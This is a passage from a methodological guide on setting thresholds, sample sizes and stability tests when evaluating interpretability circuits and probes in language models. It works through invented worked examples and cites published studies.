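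CPR and CMD score circuits differently when they outperform the full model. A faithfulness of 1.3 raises CPR, but it adds as much to CMD as a faithfulness of 0.7. CPR therefore suits finding components that help with a task, while CMD suits explaining everything the model does, including components that make its answers worse. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD because a method that correctly finds strong harmful components will include them in its small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD.

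An area also depends on the range it covers. In the invented comparison, the average height of the curve between 2% and 10% is 86.9% for method A and 84.7% for method B, but between 2% and 5% it is 76.0% for A and 77.5% for B. In the formulas for CPR and CMD, circuits that keep more than 10% of the connections make up 90% of the range. Being best at finding very small circuits therefore improves a method's score only slightly, although people have the most hope of understanding those circuits. Authors who care about small circuits should show the full curve, preferably with a logarithmic scale for size.

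Even measuring size requires a convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains that including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, and including one neuron as including the corresponding fraction of them. A different convention would move the points along the horizontal axis.

These areas work best for ranking methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, uses CMD to compare a new scoring method with older ones on Llama 3.1. But Mueller and colleagues point out that the best and worst possible values are hard to anticipate in a realistic network, so a reader can't conclude from a CMD of 0.1 alone that a method is good. And an author who wants to describe one circuit still has to choose its size.

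### Comparing with a null model

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a comparable check for neural networks. Researchers run their whole analysis on null models, such as copies of the network with random parameters, and see what scores come out. If B is the number of null models:

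p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The cutoff is then a score that null models rarely reach. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the conventional significance level of 0.05.

The paper's experiments show how much the comparison can matter. Researchers trained probes to detect whether a sentence was positive or negative, both on BERT and on 100 copies with random parameters. The probes on the real model clearly beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The null model isolates what training contributes, so the other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already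 available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

In a third experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. This time the researchers kept the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had added something, but comparing them with guessing would have overstated their contribution by including what the embeddings already explained.

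Authors can set a cutoff by comparing results with those from a fully randomised copy of the network, a randomised copy that keeps the original embeddings, a half-trained version or a set of shuffled labels. These baselines test different things and can give different cutoffs, so authors need to state which they used. Several need no retraining, which makes them practical for large models.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed five tests for circuits. Three are strict:

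- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the inputs (between 40% and 60%).
- *Independence*: when researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

The other two tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 90% of them. The partial necessity test requires that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one in at least 90% of comparisons.

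Shi and colleagues applied the strict tests to six circuits. Two circuits that researchers had built into tiny models by hand passed all three tests. The other four were found in trained models. The circuit for repetition passed independence and minimality, the one for function parameters passed only minimality, and the ones for the recipient's name and the later year passed none. About half of the later-year circuit's connections were unnecessary, as were about a fifth of the recipient circuit's. Yet these two circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Whether they count as good circuits therefore depends on the test, so a paper should report both the strict tests and the comparison with random circuits.

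Shi and colleagues also chose the cutoffs within the tests, including the 90%, the ten-point tolerance in the equivalence test and the significance level of 0.05. A circuit passes the equivalence test unless the data show a difference, so it can pass with a small sample and fail with a larger one. Suppose a circuit beats the model on only 30% of the inputs tested. If the true rate were 40%, the lower limit of the tolerance, a rate this low would occur about 0.2% of the time with 200 inputs, so the circuit fails. With 20 inputs it would occur about a quarter of the time, so the circuit passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

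Beating a null model is also a low bar. In the invented study, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, so even an unrelated circuit would agree with it about half the time. Suppose 100 random circuits of the same size agree with it on between 41% and 61% of prompts. The real circuit agrees on 90%, which gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, but a circuit that agreed on only 62% would get the same p. The comparison rules out chance as the explanation for the score, but the researchers still need another reason to call the circuit good.

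### Weighing the cost of errors

If someone will act on a verdict, the consequences of mistakes can determine the cutoff. Suppose a company uses a probe to detect harmful requests. It runs the probe on 100,000 harmless inputs and 10 harmful ones, with a cutoff that gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The probe then raises 1,000 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so the share of alarms that are right is:

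9 / (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

The alarm's reliability depends on how rare harmful inputs are, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half of the alarms to be right.

A higher cutoff usually lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Suppose a stricter cutoff gives a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and a detection rate of 60%. It would produce 10 false alarms and 6 correct ones, so 37.5% of alarms would be right, but the probe would miss 4 harmful inputs instead of 1. The company would have 990 fewer false alarms and 3 more misses, so the stricter cutoff is better if a miss is less than 330 times as bad as a false alarm. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each false alarm, 330 of them take 55 hours, and the company can ask whether catching one more harmful input is worth that time.

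The same reasoning applies to a circuit that someone plans to use. An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour may accept a circuit with some unnecessary components, because leaving out a necessary one could allow the behaviour to survive. If deleting too much would damage other abilities, a stricter cutoff makes more sense.

This defence gives the clearest reason for a particular value, but it needs information that researchers often don't have. The share of harmful inputs may be unknown or may change once attackers learn about the probe. People may also disagree about how serious a miss is. Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure too. If a probe raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30 in 100,000 (the upper end of a 95% interval). When the claim is purely scientific, such as that a feature is interpretable, there may be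 no practical consequences of errors to weigh.

### Fixing the cutoff on separate data

Whatever the reason for a cutoff, authors can choose it before they see the test results. Choe and colleagues split each dataset into images with only class labels for training, a small set with marked objects for tuning, and a test set for the final score. The tuning set contained 10 images per class for ImageNet and about 5 for the birds. Their protocol forbids checking the test score several times with different settings. Mueller and colleagues go further and keep one test set private, so participants have to submit their circuits for scoring. In the recipient task, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

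Choosing a threshold on data separate from the test set prevents authors from picking the value that makes their test result look best. It doesn't ensure that the threshold is sensible, however. A threshold tuned on a few examples may be far from the best one, and it may not suit other kinds of input.

Choe and colleagues broke this rule in their measure for boxes, which uses each method's best cutoff on the test set. That makes the comparison between methods fairer, but it can overstate how well a method would work for someone without annotated images. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell significantly when they chose the cutoff from the image alone and the model from class labels alone. They recovered much of the lost accuracy by using automatically generated boxes in place of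 human ones.

The two invented researchers could write down in advance that they will keep the smallest of the 2%, 5% and 10% circuits that agrees with the model on at least 85% of a tuning set. They can use the 200 new prompts from the last section for tuning. The 5% circuit agreed with the model on 86% of those prompts. If the 2% circuit agreed on 60%, the rule selects the 5% circuit. On a third set of 200 prompts, the chosen circuit agrees on 169, or 84.5%. The researchers should report that figure and keep the 85% threshold. Lowering it to 80% afterwards would turn a narrow miss into a success without changing the circuit, and readers can already see that 84.5% is practically the same as 85%.

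A reasonable default for most circuit papers would be to plot the whole curve, with the scores of random circuits beneath it for comparison. Authors need a single cutoff only when they describe one circuit or when someone has to act on the result. In those cases, a written rule or an estimate of the harm from errors is worth the effort.

### Choices that act like thresholds

Some choices involve no cutoff but can change a verdict just as easily. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions behind every ablation test of a circuit:

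- the granularity, such as whole attention heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- the value that replaces the original activity
- the positions in the text at which to replace it
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same decisions throughout.

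The original test of the recipient circuit replaced components outside it with their average activity at particular positions in the text. The circuit then recovered 87% of the full model's gap between the right and the wrong name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other choices. Ablating connections instead of components gave higher scores, and with specific positions the median was well over 100%. Using activity from another prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations even gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name. If a reviewer demanded at least 80% faithfulness, the same circuit would pass or fail depending on the ablation. (The difference between edge-level and source-level scores in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study is another case of this.)

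The score also depends on how the average is calculated. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a higher score for the recipient circuit. Some prompts in their study scored tens of thousands of percent, which is likely when the model's gap is close to zero. A paper should therefore give the formula for its average and show the spread across prompts.

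Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting a component's activity to zero destroys everything it carries, while replacing it with activity from a similar prompt preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. They illustrate this with a small hand-built model that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection is essential under zero ablation, but replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had graded three search methods that used replacement against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three methods score connections, each recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

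They conclude that many of these decisions have no single right answer. But some follow from the claim. Authors who describe a circuit as a set of connections should ablate connections, and those who specify positions in the text should test at those positions. For the rest, they should decide what the circuit is supposed to do. An author who wants to include the mechanism that recognises that a name should come next needs zero ablation, while one who takes that mechanism for granted can use mean ablation.

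Several circuits may get a perfect faithfulness score under the same ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model's input is 0 or 1, two internal components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If researchers ablate components by setting them to 0, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all match the model on every input. A stricter faithfulness cutoff can't separate them because all three score 100%, and preferring smaller circuits still leaves a tie between A and B.

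The researchers resolve the question with another experiment, in which they give the model a 0 but force A to 1. The full model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0 because it ignores A. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the candidates. If they don't, they should report that several circuits fit.

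Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that a cutoff can make the circuits of two trained models look more alike than they are. They extracted circuits from two models that predict the next step in short logical proofs, an ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They then chose the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit and compared the two sets. The Jaccard index was 0.666, but most of this overlap came from how the code broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the code took tied heads in the order of their numbering. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the counts hadn't changed. The cutoff of ten had forced a choice among heads that the data couldn't rank, so the first index was not good evidence that the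 models share a mechanism.

Sheng and Fu also varied a more conventional threshold, the limit on a circuit's prediction error. For one type of circuit, they kept the smallest version within the limit and then ranked three training conditions by circuit size. The ranking changed when the limit rose from 0.04 to 0.08. However, switching between two ways of representing the attention heads didn't change the ranking at any limit they tried. A result that is stable under one choice can change with another, so a single robustness check isn't enough. Sheng and Fu ask authors to report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and its threshold, the treatment of ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

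Authors can go one step further and vary the linked choices together with the cutoff. Suppose the two invented researchers used average activity for their original ablation and now repeat the test on the same prompts with two alternatives. The invented results show how often the circuit gives the model's answer:

| Replacement for activity outside the circuit | 2% kept | 5% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
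| Average activity | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Activity from another prompt | 57% | 78% | 94% |
| Zero | 50% | 61% | 88% |

The circuit with 5% of the connections does well only under average ablation, while the one with 10% reaches at least 88% in every row. The researchers can keep their 5% figure if they name the type of ablation beside it. To claim that the result doesn't depend on the type of ablation, they should describe the circuit with 10%.

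## Deciding how many inputs, components and runs are enough

The sample size an evaluation needs depends on what its claim is about. A claim about prompts needs many prompts, a claim about features needs many features, and a claim about models needs many models. Statisticians call the thing being counted the unit of analysis. An evaluation that tests ten thousand prompts on one model has a sample size of one for any claim about models in general.

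The invented study, with the extra tests from the section on generalisation, makes claims about four different units:

| Claim | Unit | Sample so far |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit gives the model's answer on agreement prompts | Prompts and templates | 200 prompts from 4 templates |
| Most features are interpretable | Features | 40 |
| The search finds the same circuit each time | Complete searches | 2 |
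| Language models contain such a circuit | Models | 2, from one family |

### Intervals for a proportion

The two invented researchers judged 30 of 40 features interpretable, or 75%. Another 40 features would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the figure is. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p from n independent observations, a good choice is the Wilson interval, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

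(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 of 40 this gives 60% to 86%, so the same two judges might accept anywhere from about 9,600 to 13,700 of the 16,000 features. The width of this range depends almost entirely on the sample size of 40. It would be nearly the same if the model had a million features, as long as the researchers drew their 40 at random. They would need about 70 features to estimate the percentage to within 10 points either way, and about 290 to estimate it to within 5 points.

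The evidence for a claim about a subgroup is only the sample from that subgroup. If 8 of the 40 features belong to the circuit and the researchers judged 6 of those interpretable, the rate is also 75%, but the interval now runs from 41% to 93%.

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) more closely as the sample grows. The approximation fails in small samples, most visibly near 0% and 100%. For 38 of 40 features, the formula gives 88% to 102%, while the Wilson interval is 83% to 99%. For 40 of 40, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%.

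Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters for small language-model evaluations. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they knew the model's true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on samples drawn with replacement from the data, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals held up at every size, as did Bayesian intervals that start from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. (For the 40 features, the Bayesian interval is also about 60% to 86%.)

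The simulation slightly favoured the Bayesian intervals because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They decline to name a sample size above which the approximation becomes safe, because that size depends on the data. The Wilson interval is a practical choice at any sample size, since it is available in SciPy, a standard Python library, and has no drawback in large samples.

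### Prompts that resemble one another

For the circuit's 180 matches on 200 prompts, the Wilson interval is 85% to 93%. But this treats the prompts as 200 independent observations, and they come from four templates. If a template suits the circuit, most of its 50 prompts will succeed together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
- effective sample = n / design effect

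Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between prompts from the same template. ρ is 0 if prompts from the same template are no more alike than prompts from different templates, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 200 prompts give about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the interval widens to 76–96%.

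More prompts from the same four templates would hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 40 here. More templates would help a great deal. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1 and that the circuit matches the model on 90% of prompts:

| Design | Total prompts | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 templates, 50 prompts each | 200 | 34 | 76–96% |
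| 4 templates, 2,500 prompts each | 10,000 | 40 | 77–96% |
| 40 templates, 5 prompts each | 200 | 143 | 84–94% |
| 200 templates, 1 prompt each | 200 | 200 | 85–93% |

The correction can be large in real evaluations. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024; not the Miller who studied ablation choices) calculated standard errors for models from Anthropic, his employer. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for questions that share a passage, so the test gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the same correction won't suit every test.

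The invented researchers can't simply estimate ρ from their data, because four templates are too few. Their four new templates show the problem. The circuit was correct on 45, 44, 41 and 18 of 50 prompts, an average of 37. Evan Miller's formula, for templates of equal size, uses the distance of each template from that average:

clustered standard error = √(8² + 7² + 4² + 19²) / 200 = 11.1 percentage points

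If the 200 prompts were independent, the standard error would be 3.1 points. But nearly all of the difference comes from the template with the adverb. Without that template, the clustered standard error is 2.0 points and the ordinary one is 2.8, which would suggest that prompts from the same template resemble each other less than prompts from different ones.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly included differences between clusters had the right coverage. When there are only a few templates, it is better to report the score for each one and show the interval for several values of ρ. For the original score of 180 out of 200, the interval is 83% to 94% if ρ is 0.02 and 64% to 98% if ρ is 0.3.

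### Comparing two results

The circuit's score fell from 90% on the original 200 prompts to 86% on 200 new ones. If d is the difference between two proportions from separate samples, its approximate 95% interval is:

d ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the fall of 4 points, this gives an interval of −2 to 10 points, even before allowing for templates. The data are therefore compatible with both no fall and a fall of 10 points. A paper that wrote "the score did not drop significantly, so the circuit generalises" would be treating the failure to detect a drop as evidence that there was none.

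Comparisons are more precise when both methods are tested on the same prompts, because some prompts are hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. In the invented comparison of search methods, method A's circuit matched the model on 90% of prompts and method B's on 85%. Suppose both were tested on the same 200 prompts, with 14 that A alone matched and 4 that B alone matched. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives an interval for the difference of −1.5 to 11.5 points. Using the prompt-by-prompt differences gives 0.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero. Evan Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever possible because it improves precision without requiring more prompts.

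The same quantities show how many prompts to collect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80% power and the usual significance level of 0.05, the number of independent prompts is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences. In the example, v is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875, so the researchers need about 275 prompts to detect a difference of 5 points. With 200 they had about a two in three chance. The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks. In an example with a v of 1/9, Evan Miller arrives at 969 questions for a difference of 3 points.

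Some tests also contain randomness within each prompt. For example, a researcher may replace activity with that from another prompt chosen at random. Averaging the results over several replacements removes some of this noise. In an example from Evan Miller with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The sample size is still 198, however, and treating it as 1,980 would repeat the mistake with the templates.

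### No failures, and only a few models

If a researcher tests an explanation on n independent cases and finds no counterexample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 50 cases that is 6%, or about one failure in every 17 prompts.

The exact version of this limit is more useful when n is very small, as it usually is for models. If all n models show an effect, the lowest success rate compatible with that result (at one-sided 95% confidence) is 0.05 to the power of 1/n:

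| Models tested, all successful | True success rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Five successes in five models therefore support a claim about "most models" only if "most" means a bare majority, because the circuit could still be missing from nearly half of the population. These limits also assume that the tested models are a random sample of the population in the claim. Training runs with different random seeds come close to that, since each seed is a draw from the same training procedure, but models from different companies do not.

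A few models give much better information about an average than about a success rate, provided that they resemble each other. In an invented example, the researchers repeat the circuit search in five training runs, and the circuits match their models on 83%, 86%, 79%, 88% and 84% of prompts. The mean is 84% and the standard deviation is 3.4 points. For five values, the 95% confidence interval is the mean ± 2.78 × 3.4 / √5, or 80% to 88%. With only the first two runs, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval would be 65% to 104%, which is too wide to be useful. Going from two runs to five therefore narrows the interval far more than going from 200 prompts to 500.

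Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) showed in *The MultiBERTs* that results from a single training run can be misleading. They trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times, varying the starting values and the order of the training text. They then used each version to build systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was similar across versions, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. But gender bias, measured as the correlation between a system's errors on 60 occupations and the share of women or men in those jobs, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one version could have reported a bias anywhere in that range, with no way to tell from their data whether the result would hold across training runs.

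Sellam and colleagues also compared two ways of using text with swapped pronouns to reduce the bias. One continued training an existing model on this text, and the other trained a new model on it from the beginning. The second had a bias score 0.064 lower on average. To test this difference, they repeatedly resampled both the training runs and the occupations, with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time, a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. The p-value was 0.132, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It was 0.005 when they resampled only the training runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, so ignoring either source of variation would have made the result look much stronger.

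These experiments concern a model's behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to a circuit or a probe. A result from one training run supports a claim about that trained model, but a claim about the training procedure, or about "transformers", requires measuring how results vary between runs as well as between prompts.

### Testing many components at once

An interpretability study may test thousands of components in a single model. Suppose researchers test each of 16,000 features for a different response to singular and plural nouns, and count a p-value below 0.05 as a discovery. Even if none of the features distinguishes singular from plural, about 800 will pass by chance. The same failure to correct for the number of tests produced apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon.

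The Bonferroni correction, one of three common corrections for multiple testing, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 16,000 tests, a feature's p-value must be below 0.05 / 16,000, or about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false discoveries and limits their expected share. The researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that satisfies:

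p-value in position k ≤ 0.05 × k / 16,000

They accept that feature and all those before it. If the last one to pass is in position 120, its p-value is at most 0.000375, and they accept 120 features. On average, no more than 5% of accepted features are false discoveries, which would be about six here. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlation between tests, but not all.

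The third method suits features that are strongly correlated. The researchers shuffle the singular and plural labels across the prompts, recalculate every feature's score and record only the largest. After 1,000 shuffles, they set the cutoff at the value that the largest score exceeded in 5% of the shuffles. This is another use of a null model. It also needs far fewer shuffles than combining shuffling with Bonferroni, where reaching a p-value as small as 0.000003 would take more than 300,000. If the prompts come in singular and plural pairs, the researchers should swap labels only within pairs.

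None of this applies directly to the invented circuit, because the researchers ranked its connections and kept the top 5% instead of testing them. A ranking always has a top 5%, even in a network where no connection matters. To report how important a chosen connection is, the researchers should measure its effect again on held-out prompts, as they would for the circuit's overall score.

### How much circuits vary from sample to sample

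The estimates discussed so far have been percentages or averages. Estimating a circuit is more complicated, because a slightly different set of prompts can change which connections belong to it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

Circuit discovery can be treated as an estimation problem in two steps. A connection's effect on a prompt is the change in the output when the connection carries activity from an altered prompt instead of the original one. Researchers first use their dataset to estimate each connection's average effect over all the prompts that the claim covers, then apply a selection rule to those estimates to choose the circuit. Chance differences between datasets shift the estimates, and even a tiny shift can change which connections the rule selects.

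Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of every connection in gpt2-small, a small model from 2019, one prompt at a time. They used two of the standard tasks, naming the recipient and completing a span of years. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Most circuit searches use a faster approximation, such as edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from the model's gradients. With that method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

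A circuit can still be reliable with a spread of this size. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean, and averaging over 400 gives 5%. Either is precise enough to tell a strong connection from a negligible one. Connections near the cutoff are harder to tell apart, because many may have averages within a few percent of each other.

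To see what happened to whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 bootstrap versions of each dataset and ran the complete search on every one. They used gpt2-small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the recipient's name, the later year and subject-verb agreement. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits and the mean circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

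| Source of variation | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are highly sensitive to which prompts are sampled, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in wording. But the rows are not quite comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five model-task combinations that all three rows share, the mean Jaccard indices are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, which makes the bootstrap circuits look even less stable.

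It is also odd that bootstrap samples caused more variation than new datasets, because a bootstrap sample imitates a new sample of the same size from the same source and should vary by about the same amount. For the recipient task in Llama 3.2, the mean circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. This suggests the datasets differed in some other way, perhaps in size or composition. The 0.561 figure is good evidence that circuits can change a lot between samples, but the gap between the rows is weaker evidence about which kind of change matters most.

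Stable circuits aren't necessarily good ones either. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama circuits had fairly high Jaccard indices of 0.66 and 0.69, yet disagreed with the full model on 75% to 80% of inputs. The gpt2-small circuit for the same task had a perfect index of 1.00, but it appears to have consisted of a single connection.

The choice of search settings mattered as much as the choice of prompts. In the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search on the same data. For the later-year task, one version found 10 connections and another found 28, with 3 in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Their circuit errors were almost identical, at 0.20 and 0.19. For the recipient task, circuits with 6 and 9 connections shared one. Some of these pairs may carry out the same computation in different ways, like those that Bayat Makou and colleagues found,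 but similar error rates do not establish this.

Méloux and colleagues then varied several settings at once in gpt2-small and collected 330 circuits for the later-year task. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent appeared in 91.5%. When the researchers created the altered prompts by adding random noise, the circuits also changed with the strength of the noise.

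Their results have limits, most of which they acknowledge. They tested only edge attribution patching and its variants, although they argue that any method that averages over a dataset and then applies a cutoff has the same problem. Computing exact effects was feasible only in the smallest model. The three tasks follow fairly clear rules, so less well-defined behaviour may give different results. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so a low score may reflect changes in minor connections while the important ones stay the same. Instability also does not prove that no single correct circuit exists, since more data or better approximations might reduce the instability.

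### Is a Jaccard index of 0.8 a good bar?

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index from at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest that a circuit should score above 0.8 before researchers call it stable. Such a threshold is convenient for reviewers, but its meaning depends on the size of the circuit.

Changing one connection lowers the Jaccard index between two circuits more when the circuits are small. Two circuits with 3 connections each that share 2 have an index of 2/4, or 0.5, while two with 25 each that share 24 have an index of 24/26, or 0.92. In general, two circuits with k connections each that differ in one have an index of (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is below 0.8 when k is less than 9. Many of the circuits in the Llama experiments were about that small.

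Very large circuits have the opposite problem. Two random selections that each contain 90% of a model's connections have an expected index of about 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.82, so they would pass the bar by chance. Authors can correct for this by comparing the index J with its expected value for random circuits of the same size, J₀:

corrected index = (J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

For circuits with 5% of the connections, J₀ is only about 0.03 and the correction hardly matters.

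The index is also low when two circuits differ greatly in size, even if one contains the other. In one comparison with Llama 3.2, a circuit with 7 connections and another with 448 had an index of 0.016. That is about 7/448, so the larger circuit must have contained all of the smaller one. A reader who saw only the index would think that the two searches had found unrelated mechanisms.

A reasonable compromise is to report the index with the circuit sizes and the number of shared connections, and to treat a score below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. A circuit of 5 connections that scores 0.67 because one connection sometimes changes may be better understood than a circuit of 10,000 connections that scores 0.85.

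Researchers can also report how often each connection appears, which is more informative than a single average. *CIRCUS* (2026) calculates the effects once, prunes the result under many settings and scores each connection from 0 to 1 by how often it survives. The consensus circuit contains only the connections that survive every time. The scores show which connections depend on the analyst's choice of settings, but the prompts stay fixed, so the method doesn't replace the bootstrap. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same when the dataset changes by no more than a stated amount.

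### Bootstrapping a circuit

Evan Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages, where a formula gives the standard error directly, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it does badly in small samples. But no simple formula exists for the variation of a circuit, so here the bootstrap is worth its cost. For the invented study, the steps are:

1. Fix the search method, the cutoff, the type of ablation and every other setting.
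2. Draw 200 prompts with replacement from the original 200. About 127 different prompts will appear, some of them several times, and about 73 will be left out.
3. Run the whole search again on this sample, including the ranking and the cutoff.
4. Record which connections the new circuit contains, and test it on the prompts that were left out or on a separate test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 100 times.
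6. Report the average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits, the range of the test scores, and how often each connection appeared.

A common shortcut is to keep the original importance ranking and resample only the test prompts. This measures the uncertainty in one circuit's score, but not whether the search would have found a different circuit.

The 100 circuits form 4,950 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each circuit appears in 99 of them. Dividing the spread of the indices by the square root of 4,950 would therefore give far too small a standard error. More repetitions only make the estimate of the existing sample's uncertainty more precise, without adding data.

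Suppose the researchers get an average index of 0.45, close to the 0.42 between their first circuit and the one from new prompts. Of the original circuit's connections, 40% appear in at least 90 of the 100 new circuits, 35% in 50 to 89, and 25% in fewer than 50. The researchers can describe the first group as a stable core and test it alone. They should not assume it works, since the connections that recurred in all five of Bayat Makou and colleagues' conditions recovered only a small part of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model.

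Drawing individual prompts keeps the four templates in every sample, so this bootstrap doesn't measure how the results would vary with other templates. To include that variation, the researchers have to draw whole templates with replacement and keep all the prompts in each. With four templates there are only 35 different combinations, and four of them consist of a single template drawn four times, so the result would be too crude to use. The procedure would work well with 40 templates.

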